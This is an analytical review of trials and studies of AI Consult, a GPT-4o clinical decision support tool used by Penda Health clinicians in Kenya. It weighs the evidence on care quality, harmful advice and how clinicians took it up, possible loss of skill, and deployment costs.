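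The tool had much less effect before Penda began to promote it. In February, clinicians had some initial training but no coaching, and diagnostic and treatment errors fell by so little that the change could have been due to chance. From March, Penda added coaching, peer rankings and public recognition for good use, and the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert dropped to 20%. The share stayed at 40% among the other clinicians, whose software logged alerts without displaying them.

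Korom and colleagues credit the promotion for the stronger effect, and they are probably right in part. But Penda also spent February speeding up slow responses and rewriting prompts, so clinicians had a better tool in March. The difference between the two periods is also less certain than the paper implies, with a p-value, calculated from the published confidence intervals, of about 0.07 for treatment errors and 0.18 for diagnostic errors. If coaching accounts for most of the gain, a health system that installs only the software would probably see results closer to February's.

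### Better notes and unchanged prescriptions in the Kenyan trial

The trial's panel of six physicians read the records of 2,000 visits and rated how far they agreed, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", that the diagnosis was appropriate, the note comprehensive and the treatment plan appropriate. For these ratings, an odds ratio above 1 favours the tool. The adjusted odds ratios were 1.74 for the diagnosis (1.28 to 2.36), 1.68 for the note (1.24 to 2.27) and 1.71 for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34).

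The ratio of 1.71 compares the odds of a plan getting a higher rating, at any point on the five-point scale, with and without the tool. The increase in the number of appropriate plans is smaller than 71%. If, hypothetically, 60% of plans without the tool earned at least "agree", a ratio of 1.71 would raise this to 72%, which would still be a substantial improvement.

The three ratios are oddly similar, given that in the 2025 study the tool helped three times as much with history-taking as with investigations. Physicians who let a general impression of each note influence all three answers would probably produce such similar ratios, but so would a tool that helped evenly. The panel may also have known, or guessed, which notes came from officers with the tool. Agweyu and colleagues describe hiding this for the judgments of treatment failure but do not mention doing so for the notes. The same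 six physicians also reviewed 1,000 pieces of AI Consult's advice, so they would have known its style.

The researchers also counted specific decisions about antibiotics, malaria drugs and a few conditions that they had chosen in advance as markers of good care. These counts depend less on general impressions, because a clinician either starts treatment for high blood pressure or does not.

| Decision | With the tool | Without the tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
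|---|---|---|---|
| Correct antibiotic use in feverish patients, including giving none | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Malaria drug given without a positive test (lower is better) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 7 of 29 (24%) | 0.76 (0.17 to 3.43) |
| New diagnosis of hypertension in adults | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Treatment started after that diagnosis | 23 of 132 (17%) | 36 of 153 (24%) | 0.68 (0.37 to 1.23) |
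| Acute malnutrition diagnosed in children under 5 | 49 of 130 (38%) | 43 of 120 (36%) | 0.91 (0.50 to 1.64) |
| Child referred to a nutritionist | 44 of 130 (34%) | 35 of 120 (29%) | 1.14 (0.61 to 2.13) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, partly because some of the groups are very small. Only 59 patients, for example, received a malaria drug. But for antibiotics, the diagnosis of malnutrition and both hypertension measures, the whole confidence interval lies below 1.7. Although the outcomes are not quite comparable, an improvement as large as the panel's ratings suggest looks unlikely for those decisions.

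Hypertension is the most informative case because the comparison covers more than 5,500 adults and the benefit of treatment is beyond doubt. Mateen also gave it as an example of a diagnosis that needs no local tailoring. Yet officers with the tool neither diagnosed hypertension nor started treatment more often than colleagues without it.

With the tool, 76% of feverish patients received antibiotics, compared with 79% without it. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the habit of prescribing antibiotics for fever may be too ingrained for advice to change, or that the group was too small to show an effect. Among patients who needed an antibiotic, officers with the tool made fewer poor or unsafe choices (5 of 29, against 14 of 48), and spending on antibiotics across the whole trial fell slightly. Both results favour the tool, but the first is based on only 19 poor or unsafe choices.

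The only significant difference was in type 2 diabetes, where officers with the tool classified fewer adults as at risk, 50% against 54% (0.88, 0.78 to 0.98). This looks like a worse result, but Agweyu and colleagues suggest it was an improvement, because the tool may have recognised that some patients already had diabetes, which moved them out of the at-risk group. To explain the whole gap, the tool's arm would need about 135 more adults with known diabetes than the control arm. The paper does not report how many patients had known diabetes, but it reports 32 patients diagnosed with diabetes with the tool and 33 without.

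Chance is at least as good an explanation. The researchers made nine such comparisons without correcting for their number. If the tool made no difference and the comparisons were independent, at least one p-value as low as this one (0.023) would appear about one time in five. The classification had little practical effect anyway, because officers in both arms tested only 5% to 6% of the patients they considered at risk.

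### Text copied from the tool

Officers could copy parts of AI Consult's advice straight into the record, so their notes could have improved while diagnoses of hypertension and prescriptions for fever stayed the same. A note containing the model's sentences would look more comprehensive. A plan that listed warning signs and a follow-up date would look more appropriate, even if the officer mentioned neither to the patient. Copying could therefore raise all three ratings by similar amounts.

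That matches the trial's results, but nobody has shown that it happened. Copied text can also reflect a real decision. An officer who pastes in advice to stop an antibiotic and then removes the antibiotic from the order has changed the treatment.

Patients' exit interviews are a weak check on whether clinicians' decisions improved. They covered how thorough the consultation was and how clearly the clinician explained the next steps, and overall satisfaction was the same in both arms. Patients might have noticed if clinicians had passed on much fuller plans, but at least three-quarters of patients gave 4 or 5 out of 5, so scores had little room to rise.

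The trial's researchers have promised to deposit the officers' entries, the tool's advice and the panel's raw scores for the 2,000 visits. These data should allow a better test of whether decisions improved. An analyst could measure how much of each note repeats the advice, then check whether notes with no copied text also scored higher than those from the control arm.

### Physicians who had seen the patient

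*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) addressed the problem more directly. The study ran from January to May 2025 at two private clinics in Kano, northern Nigeria, with 21 community health extension workers. These workers have a three-year diploma focused on outreach and basic care, and are often the main providers in rural clinics.

Each of 660 patients saw a health worker, who wrote a care plan and sent it to an LLM. After reading the model's advice, the worker wrote a second plan with any changes they thought right. A physician then examined the patient again and provided the treatment, so nobody received care based on either of the worker's plans. Research staff offered laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection to patients with matching symptoms. The physician then judged the worker's two plans, labelled A and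 B, without being told which was written after the advice. A software fault had put the plans in a fixed order during the first weeks, so the physicians' ratings come from 450 later patients.

In response to the model's advice, the workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients, diagnoses for 41% and tests for 33%. In 95% of cases, they reported that the model had helped them provide better care.

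The physicians who reviewed the treatment plans found little overall improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the advice lowered this share by 0.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 2. For these clinics, that rules out a fall as large as the 7-point one in treatment errors at Penda. Missing diagnoses were as common after the advice as before it. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38%. The share that the physicians thought could do the most severe harm fell by about one point, which was borderline statistically significant. Unhelpful tests rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

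The laboratory results are consistent with the physicians' assessments. Of the 79 positive results across the three conditions, the workers' plans had included the right test in 19 cases before the advice and 20 after it. After the advice, the workers requested fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. Treatment that did not match the test results was about as common after the advice as before.

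Abaluck and colleagues then had three academic physicians from Kano review the written notes of 59 of these patients, with two reviewers per patient. Like the raters in Kenya, the reviewers had not met the patients. The share of plans in which they found errors was 16 percentage points lower for the assisted plans than for the originals, and they chose the assisted plan as less harmful much more often. For the same 59 patients, the examining physicians found a drop in errors of less than 4 points, which could be due to chance, and had no clear preference between the plans.

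The size of the gap is uncertain because the group is small and the researchers selected it for large or sharply changed harm ratings. Before seeing the results, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues had made the examining physicians' judgments and the match between treatment and test results their main outcomes, and the later reviewers' ratings a secondary one, in their advance plan for the analysis (*Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, 2025).

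The examining physicians may not have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whom the model kept flagging even though its prompt listed hypertension as a low priority. In one example from the paper, a worker planned to give naproxen for a painful leg joint, and the model advised rechecking a blood pressure reading of 163/107 first, because such painkillers can raise blood pressure. The academic reviewers valued this kind of advice. The examining physicians may have thought that the patient had come about something else or would not keep taking the tablets, or they may have underestimated a long-term danger. Their own testing was also an imperfect standard. They ordered the right test for only 16 of the 79 positive results, although they ordered far fewer unnecessary tests than the workers did.

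The model suggested almost four changes per patient. About half would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's, and about a third would have moved it further away. The workers adopted a third of the suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Abaluck and colleagues then reran the model with the physician's description of the patient in place of the worker's. Its advice on tests improved, but its advice on prescriptions barely changed, so poor notes only partly explain the unhelpful suggestions.

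This evidence should lower confidence in AI Consult, but by less than a failed trial of AI Consult itself would. The working paper's main text does not name the model, but *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025) calls it "GPT4", which could mean GPT-4 or the later GPT-4o that Penda uses. The Nigerian workers received a few paragraphs of advice once, after they had finished a plan, whereas AI Consult comments throughout the visit. They also received no coaching like Penda's, and 77% of the patients had problems that the workers would normally have referred to a physician.

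In a presentation of early results, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) add that the study took place outside the malaria season, and that these workers were better trained than most and knew nobody would act on their plans. A worker who expects a physician to take over may think less hard about which advice to accept.

Even so, the Nigerian results weaken the evidence that supporters often cite from clinicians' own opinions of the tool. All 36 Penda clinicians who answered the 2025 survey about AI Consult said it improved the quality of their care. The workers in Kano were almost as enthusiastic about the advice they received, but physicians who had examined the patients judged that it made little difference to the workers' plans.

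### What a rating of notes can show

A physician who reads a note can judge whether the diagnosis fits the recorded symptoms and whether the treatment fits the diagnosis. The physician can therefore catch a wrong dose, an antibiotic prescribed without a reason, or a blood count that nobody acted on. The tool probably caused the improvement in these respects in the 2025 study, because the study used random assignment and blind rating.

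A physician rating a visit from its notes cannot judge what the clinician failed to ask, see or write down. If the clinician never listens to a child's heart, a tidy note about a cold can still earn full marks. AI Consult has the same limitation. At Penda, the 2025 raters found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the tool's last signal on the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. This is reassuring about the alerts, because physicians who had never heard of the tool largely agreed with it about which notes were bad. It also means that the ratings measure the faults that the tool can correct and not the rest of the consultation.

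Penda could find out how much this matters by using the Nigerian design. A physician would re-examine a few hundred patients straight after their visits and judge the officers' plans from before and after the advice, without knowing which was which. With 450 patients, Abaluck and colleagues could estimate the change in errors to within about 3 percentage points. That would be precise enough to confirm or rule out the 7-point fall in treatment errors that Korom and colleagues reported.

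## Harmful advice and how clinicians responded to it

The second premise of the case for deployment is that the tool is safe. Supporters argue this largely on the grounds that AI Consult only advises, so bad advice affects a patient only if a trained clinician accepts it. Korom and colleagues write that this arrangement helped give Penda's leaders the confidence to try the tool with half of their clinicians. In the University of Birmingham's press release, Denniston says the trial shows that AI "can be integrated safely into real clinical workflows".

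Clinicians' judgement protects patients from the tool's bad advice only if they can tell it from good advice. If they accept both equally often, they reduce the tool's benefits and harms by the same proportion. The health workers in Kano barely filtered the advice they received, and the evidence from Penda is mixed.

### Harmful advice in the first version

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Health*, March 2026) examined the version of AI Consult that clinicians opened with a button. The researchers sampled visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had asked for the longest of the four kinds of advice. Thirty Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 records, comparing the notes written before the advice, the advice, and the final notes. Most records had a single reviewer.

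The reviewers found invented or clinically inaccurate content in 50 responses (3.4%). GPT-4o misread "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, without allowing for Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. The reviewers judged that 99% of responses agreed wholly or mostly with local guidelines.

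The reviewers considered advice in 115 responses (7.8%) actively harmful. They rated the concern as major in 37 cases and minor in 78. The most common problems were an unsuitable medicine (54 cases) and failure to mention a critical alternative diagnosis (37).

Most of this advice would have looked sound. Only 50 responses contained invented content and 14 departed from the guidelines, so at least 65 of the 115 harmful responses contained nothing invented, and at least 101 mostly followed the guidelines. A health ministry that tested a tool only for hallucinations and guideline agreement would miss most of the harmful advice.

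The clinicians' own notes were worse than the tool's advice. The reviewers found a safety concern in 547 records (37%) as they stood before the tool gave any advice, and in 137 of those the possible harm was severe or life-threatening. A tool that is wrong 8% of the time could still do a lot of good in these clinics if clinicians followed its advice when it was right.

The 7.8% figure also depends heavily on who does the rating. Penda's own quality team audited 100 random cases soon after the tool's launch and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could score. If the true rate had been 7.8%, only about one in 3,000 such audits would have found none. The two groups of reviewers must have applied different standards or looked at rather different advice.

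### Asymmetric adoption

Of the 115 harmful responses, 67 (58%) left a trace in the final notes. Clinicians adopted the advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42. On the other side of the ledger, the tool's advice reduced a risk already present in the clinician's notes in 118 visits. The abstract describes all 118 risks as "fully mitigated", but the results section counts 67 removed fully and 51 partly. (The two 67s are a coincidence.)

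Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 22% of the beneficial advice and 58% of the harmful advice, a difference they call asymmetric adoption. Beneficial advice was far more common, but any given piece of harmful advice was more likely to end up in the notes.

The 22% figure is slightly too low. It appears to divide the 118 successes by all 538 visits in which a risk was reduced or left in place, including 58 in which the reviewers did not credit the tool with helpful guidance. Excluding those 58 visits gives 25%, which hardly narrows the gap.

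The meaning of "adopting" harmful advice is a more serious problem. The researchers later audited the 37 major cases and found that many were judgement calls and most were omissions, such as when the tool endorsed a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. One reviewer had contributed 10 of the 37. A clinician "adopts" an endorsement by doing nothing, whereas adopting helpful advice usually requires a change. Clinicians made no change in response to the tool in 62% of visits, so inertia alone could produce much of the difference between the adoption rates for harmful and helpful advice.

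That explanation would be less alarming than gullibility, because the patient would have received the same drug without the tool. It would still be a concern, because a clinician who is about to prescribe the wrong drug loses a chance to reconsider when the tool agrees. The paper does not report how many of the 67 cases were of this kind, but not all were. In one published example, a clinician followed a harmful recommendation and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic.

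Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the visits with harmful advice and found no patient who had come to harm. The advice reached the notes in 67 cases, which is too few to rule out harm in up to about one such case in 23.

### A thousand red alerts in the trial

In the trial, which tested version 2.0, the panel of six family physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with a red alert. They rated 49.4% definitely safe and appropriate and 42.4% mostly so, 91.8% in all. They were neutral on another 4.0%, and rated 3.1% somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 1.1% clearly so.

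The physicians also judged how the clinical officers had responded. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel considered 71.6% of these responses unjustified. That last figure sounds like an indictment of the clinician as a safeguard. The flow diagram published by Agweyu and colleagues gives the counts behind it:

| Officer's response | Safe advice | Neutral advice | Unsafe advice | All alerts | Responses judged unjustified |
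|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 180 | 6 | 9 | 195 | 15 |
| Followed partly | 532 | 25 | 16 | 573 | 487 |
| Not followed | 206 | 9 | 17 | 232 | 214 |
| Total | 918 | 40 | 42 | 1,000 | 716 |

Officers' main failing was not fully following good advice. In 701 of the 716 unjustified responses, the officer followed the advice only partly or not at all. In the other 15, the officer followed it fully when the panel thought they should not have.

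The panel was also strict about partial use, faulting 487 of the 573 responses in which officers followed only some of the advice, although following two suggestions out of three can be sensible. Excluding these cases lowers the share of responses judged unjustified from 72% to 54%. The panel saw only the record, and officers sometimes know more than it contains. One clinician in Penda's 2025 survey complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting everything.

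Officers filtered the advice to some extent. They rejected 40% of the unsafe advice outright, compared with 22% of the safe advice, a gap that chance would rarely produce. This is the reverse of the 2024 pattern. However, they followed unsafe advice exactly about as often as safe advice (21% and 20%), and they acted at least partly on 25 of the 42 pieces of unsafe advice.

Those 25 are 2.5% of red alerts. By the end of the 2025 study, roughly a third of visits began with a red response. If a third of visits produced one red alert each, officers would act on unsafe advice in a little under 1% of visits, or about 3,300 of Penda's 400,000 visits a year. Most of those visits would probably end without lasting harm, and officers would act on safe red-alert advice about 28 times as often.

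The rate of harmful advice fell from 7.8% in the 2024 sample to 4.2% in the trial sample, but it is hard to attribute the drop to improvements in the tool. The prompt did improve, since the first version had no summary of Kenyan guidelines. However, the 2024 sample consisted of long consultations that clinicians had asked for, perhaps on their harder cases, while the trial sample consisted of short warnings about notes the model had already flagged as dangerous. The reviewers and rating scales also differed.

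A sample of red alerts also excludes cases where the tool gave a dangerous plan a green signal. In the 2025 study, physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the tool's last signal on treatment was green. Many of those errors were presumably minor, but an officer who takes green to mean the treatment is right will often be wrong.

### Hospital admissions and deaths

The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, of which 27 were hospital admissions and 6 were deaths. Research assistants looked for such events in their follow-up calls, a study physician reviewed each one, and the expert panel decided whether the tool had contributed. The panel attributed none of them to AI Consult. An independent safety board, which could recommend stopping the trial, reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and at intervals afterwards.

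In an unplanned exploratory comparison, 14 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 17 whose clinicians did not were hospitalised or died. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94. This is consistent with anything from a 70% reduction in the odds of these events to a near doubling.

The absence of attributed events sets a limit on the risk, but a fairly loose one. If the tool causes a serious event in a proportion p of patients, the chance of seeing none among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

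(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n = 3/4,693 ≈ 0.00064

The trial cannot rule out that the tool caused serious events in as many as 6 in 10,000 patients, or about a fifth of the roughly 30 in 10,000 in the tool's arm who had a serious event of any kind. The true figure may well be far lower, or zero. At the upper limit, the tool would cause some 6,400 serious events in ten million visits.

Even this limit assumes that the panel would have recognised every event the tool caused. A wrong dose that the tool recommended is easy to trace, but it is much harder to show that a green check mark kept an officer from looking again. The trial also excluded emergency patients, whom a bad suggestion could hurt fastest.

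For these reasons, Agweyu and colleagues do not claim that care with the tool is as safe as care without it. Showing equal safety requires a non-inferiority design, in which researchers decide beforehand how much extra harm would be tolerable and then test whether the confidence interval excludes anything worse. The trial set no such limit. To rule out one extra admission or death per 1,000 patients with the usual 80% power, a trial would need about 114,000 patients, and more after accounting for patients seen by the same officer. The abstract nevertheless states that the assistance "was safe", which is a stronger claim than the discussion section supports.

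During the 2025 quality-improvement study, Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports, seven about patients whose clinicians had the tool and five about patients whose clinicians did not. Each group included one death.

The patient who died in the group without the tool was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate. AI Consult logged several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. An infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died in the group with the tool. The tool had issued red alerts recommending oxygen and a reassessment of the child's breathing. Red alerts did not display reliably that early in the rollout, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

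Korom and colleagues judge both deaths potentially preventable with correct use of the tool. That seems fair, although hindsight makes such frequent warnings look more useful than they are. In the group without the tool, nearly half of all visits began with a red response. In three other reports, the tool failed to suggest a safer course, and one of these patients received a medicine contraindicated in early pregnancy. Korom and colleagues found no report in which the advice had created a new risk.

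This is less reassuring than the trial's evidence because Penda reviewed its own cases and relied on staff to notice and report problems. Staff filed about 3 reports per 10,000 visits, whereas the trial's researchers, who phoned every patient, found about 34 serious events per 10,000.

### Over-reliance and loss of skill

Clinicians who check every suggestion today may stop checking after a year of mostly good ones. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, interviewed 42 Penda staff, 26 of them clinical officers, about the first version of the tool. Seven described early scepticism or fear that the tool would replace them. Confidence grew with training and practice, and 14 said the tool's guidance was accurate most of the time.

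Four staff members said the tool misidentified medicines, for example by classing a local cough syrup as an antibiotic. Others mentioned drugs that are not sold in Kenya, or advice on rehydration that differed from the national protocol. An experienced clinician spots such errors easily, but clinicians may have missed subtler ones. In 2024 they gave a thumbs up or down to 31% of the tool's responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive, yet the physicians who reviewed that year's records found harmful advice in 7.8% of them. Even though the ratings cover all four kinds of advice and clinicians chose which responses to rate, they are evidently a poor way to detect harmful advice.

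Obong'o and colleagues did not study dependence on the tool, and they note that little research describes what happens to clinicians when such a tool is withdrawn. The trial team also warns that prolonged reliance could erode skills, citing a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues in which doctors had been using software that marks possible growths on the video image. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats this drop as a preliminary signal, since a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effect from other changes.

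A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used similar software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before they had the software and 27.2% after it was removed. Inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this gain almost disappeared after adjustment for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few procedures in the last phase. A fall as large as the one in the 2025 study would be an odds ratio of about 0.73, just below the intervals for both groups (0.76 to 1.12 and 0.79 to 1.34). However, most of these doctors had used the software for only about 100 procedures, and a clinical officer can see that many patients within a few days.

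Neither study provides much evidence about primary care, where the skill at risk is diagnosing patients by talking to them and examining them. One point in AI Consult's favour is that the officer has to write something before the model comments. This is close to what Sánchez calls calibrated reliance, in which clinicians form a view first, treat the software's output as one piece of evidence, and check any disagreement. The fall in red first responses during the 2025 study also suggests that officers were learning, although they may partly have learned what the model rates well in a note.

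Penda may already have the data for a better test of whether the tool erodes skill. Some clinicians who had version 2.0 in the 2025 study probably lost the tool when the trial placed them in the control group. If using it had eroded their skill, they should have done worse in the trial than control clinicians who had not had version 2.0. The groups would be small and the exposure only eleven weeks, so the comparison could at most detect a large loss.

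### Proposed changes to the design

AI Consult was first redesigned because clinicians used it too little. Obong’o and colleagues found that clinicians who felt sure of themselves did not press the button for advice, even when it might have helped, so version 2.0 runs automatically. This reaches overconfident clinicians, but it also exposes every patient's care to the tool's mistakes.

The *Nature Health* paper proposes studying three narrower uses of the tool. It could advise only on certain conditions, show its advice only to a supervising physician, or be used only for training, outside patient visits. Restricting the conditions looks the most practical, but it requires knowing where the advice is reliable, and neither study's main results break down harmful advice by condition. A supervising physician would filter the advice better than a clinical officer would, but the shortage of physicians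 is the reason for having the tool. Using it only for training would avoid direct harm but lose the chance to catch an error while the patient is still in the room.

The usual remedy is to train clinicians to expect mistakes, and *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* recommends teaching them a system's typical errors. Such training is worthwhile but may not be enough, since Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians who had completed AI literacy training.

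During the 2025 study, Penda ranked clinicians by how many of their visits ended with an unresolved red alert, and the best tenth brought their rate down to zero. If about 4% of red alerts are unsafe, as in the trial, a clinician can keep a rate of zero only by following some bad advice or by rewording the notes until the alert is no longer red. It would be fairer to let officers record a reason for rejecting an alert, have a physician review a sample of those reasons, and leave justified refusals out of the ranking.

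## What deployment would cost and who would pay

The trial's cost figure of 4 US cents per patient covers only the GPT-4o calls. It excludes the salaries of the physician who reviews rejected alerts and the people who train clinicians, fix the software and keep the prompt up to date. The case for deployment depends on the tool being cheap, but most of the costs needed to judge that are unpublished.

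### What the 4 cents covers

OpenAI charges for GPT-4o by the token, at one rate for text the model reads and a higher rate for text it writes. Agweyu and colleagues multiplied the average number of tokens per consultation by the price per token. In their *Nature Health* study of the first version, Agweyu and colleagues had used the same method and arrived at a much smaller sum: $7.81 for 1,469 visits, or about half a cent each. They assumed one call per visit, with 670 tokens read and 364 written. The total fits prices of $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written:

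670 × $0.0000025 + 364 × $0.00001 = $0.0053

Version 2.0 costs seven or eight times as much per patient because it runs automatically, often several times in a visit, and each call sends a longer prompt along with the notes. At the same prices, a hypothetical visit with five calls, each reading 2,400 tokens and writing 200, would cost 4 cents. If a health ministry's own guidelines doubled the text each call reads, the cost would rise to 7 cents. It would also rise if officers revised their notes more often in response to alerts, as Penda's coaching encouraged them to do. A successor to GPT-4o could be priced differently.

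Both ends of the 95% confidence interval for the trial's cost figure are 4 cents, but that precision applies only to the prompt, model and clinics in the trial. The paper is also slightly unclear about which tokens the researchers counted, because it refers to tokens "used" in one place and "generated" in another. If they counted only what the model wrote, the true cost was higher.

Still, the model is cheap. Running it for Penda's 400,000 visits a year would cost about $16,000. *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* (Mwaniki et al., 2025) puts the cost of a model's answer to a written case at 0.8 to 1.7 cents, against $3.35 for a clinician's. That comparison is little help in budgeting for AI Consult, because the clinical officer still sees the patient and draws a salary.

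The 4 cents doesn't cover the electronic medical record, computers, reliable power and internet connection that a clinic needs before the first call. Somebody also has to connect the model to the record system, train the clinicians and answer their questions when the software fails. Guidelines and drug supplies change, so the prompt needs regular revision. Physicians have to check samples of the advice, and a new country would need its own evaluation.

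Penda's earlier work gives some idea of the scale. In its 2023 entry for a healthcare quality contest, published by IFC, Penda reported spending $250,000 on its record system and $30,000 on launching its older decision support and training staff to use it. Across its 19 facilities, that was about $13,000 each for the record system and $1,600 each for the launch and training. Korom told IFC that technology was not the most important part. Penda started with 20 conditions for about six months, and its quality team visited clinics, put up posters, held online meetings and bought cakes.

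Version 2.0 needed similar work. Korom and colleagues attribute its stronger effect to coaching and performance reports, which took up staff time that a ministry would also have to pay for.

### The saving on antibiotics

Patients in the trial's control arm spent an average of $3.85 on antibiotics, compared with $3.71 for patients whose officers had the tool. After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimate a saving of $0.15 per patient (95% confidence interval $0.04 to $0.25). They conclude that the tool may pay for itself at the operational level, but add that the "total cost of ownership" could change that conclusion.

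The central estimate is nearly four times the cost of the model, but the low end of the range only equals that cost and would leave nothing for other expenses.

Adjustment barely changes this result, unlike the one for treatment failure, so the uneven spread of patients across clinics does not seem to explain it. But the researchers chose the analysis after the trial and compared several categories of medicine without correcting for the number of comparisons. Spending was similar between the arms in almost all categories. The interval implies a p-value of roughly 0.006, which would remain significant after correction for five comparisons but not clearly for ten. The saving is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

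It is also unclear how officers saved the money. They prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients about as often with the tool as without it, but that comparison covers only 315 people, while the spending analysis covers the whole trial. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the larger group made a small difference easier to detect, or that officers chose cheaper antibiotics. If officers switched to cheaper drugs, patients saved money, but the switch did not reduce the antibiotic overuse that leads to resistant bacteria.

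Extra laboratory tests could offset the savings on medicines. The paper compares spending on medicines but not on tests, and in the Nigerian study the model's advice led health workers to plan about two more unhelpful tests per 100 patients. At an assumed price of $5 per test, that would add 10 cents per patient, nearly all of the 11 cents in savings left after paying for the model.

When a patient buys a cheaper antibiotic, the patient or the insurer saves money and the clinic loses revenue. Penda is a social enterprise, but MIT Solve's *AI-Supported Clinical Development* lists it as for-profit. A clinic that pays for AI Consult out of its own revenue is therefore paying for a tool that reduces its sales.

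A clinic would lose less than its patients gain, because it would not have to buy the medicine it no longer sells. If a clinic with 2,000 visits a month keeps 30% of the price of each antibiotic, it would lose $300 a month in sales but only $90 in profit. The model would cost another $80, so the clinic would be $170 a month worse off, while its patients and their insurers would save $300. An insurer could cover the clinic's loss and still save money, but somebody would have to negotiate that payment.

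Some clinics have other reasons to want the tool. Penda told IFC that treatment outside the guidelines had complicated its supply chain, which then carried 1,400 products, and that its earlier decision support helped new staff start work quickly. A clinic that receives a fixed sum per patient would also keep the saving.

In a public system that gives medicines away, the government pays for both AI Consult and the drugs, so it has a clearer reason to buy the tool. But it probably pays less for antibiotics than Penda's patients do. At a third of Penda's prices, the same change in prescribing would save about 5 cents per patient, barely more than the cost of the model.

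### A monthly budget for one clinic

A clinic with 2,000 visits a month is close to the average for Penda's 16 clinics. The budget below takes the set-up costs that Penda reported to IFC and spreads them over an assumed five years.

| Item | Amount per month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $80 cost | 4 cents × 2,000 visits |
| Antibiotics | $300 saving ($80 to $500) | 15 cents (4 to 25) × 2,000 visits |
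| Record system | $220 cost | $250,000 across 19 facilities |
| Launch and first training | $25 cost | $30,000 across 19 facilities |
| Devices, power, internet, integration, support, prompt upkeep, clinical review, evaluation | Unknown | No published figure |

If the clinic already has everything except the model, patients, insurers and the clinic together save about $220 a month, with a range from nothing to $420. If the clinic still uses paper records, the cost of the record system and the first training turns that saving into a loss of about $25 a month, with a range from a loss of $245 to a gain of $175. Both results exclude the last row.

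Counting the full cost of a record system as part of AI Consult's cost is somewhat unfair, since a clinic also uses its records for billing, stock and follow-up. Korom says that such systems are becoming much cheaper and that free ones exist, but he doesn't say what percentage of Kenyan clinics have one. The share of public clinics with electronic records is one of the first numbers a ministry would need, because it determines how many could start with the cheaper budget.

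The table also omits clinicians' time. If visits lengthened by 3.4 minutes, as in the 2025 study, 2,000 visits a month would take about 113 extra hours, or about two-thirds of a full-time post. The increase in the trial was under a minute, which would add less than 34 hours.

Many of the unknown costs hardly depend on the number of clinics. For example, a national team to revise the prompt, review advice and run evaluations might cost $200,000 a year. That is almost $1,700 per clinic per month if 10 clinics share it, but about $17 if 1,000 do. This is a serious argument for large deployments over small ones, provided the tool works.

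Penda and its software supplier EasyClinic have published prices only for a demonstration copy, which costs $700 to set up and up to $500 a month to host, depending on use. They will offer it for three years after the trial's publication. A buyer who paid the maximum for all three years would spend $18,700. The maximum hosting fee is more than six times the clinic's bill for GPT-4o and equals the most optimistic estimate of the clinic's saving on antibiotics.

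These figures are not commercial prices, which buyers have to negotiate separately. The price per clinic could be much lower, because many clinics can share one hosted system, or higher, because it would include support and a profit. A ministry with its own record system might not need EasyClinic's. Penda's prompt is free to download and anyone can buy access to OpenAI's models, so the ministry's main expense would be integrating them with its system.

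### Value for money

Nobody appears to have published a cost-effectiveness study comparing AI Consult's full cost with the health it adds, but the trial's estimates allow a rough calculation. The model costs $40 per 1,000 patients. If the tool prevents five treatment failures among those patients, as the trial's central estimate suggests, the model costs $8 per failure prevented. Including the record system and the initial training raises this to about $33.

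Either figure would be good value for avoiding a hospital admission, but $33 may be too much to pay to avoid a return visit for a lingering cough, and most failures were closer to the cough. The calculation also assumes a benefit that the trial did not establish. If the tool does not reduce failures, there is no meaningful cost per failure avoided, and only the savings it produces could justify paying for it.

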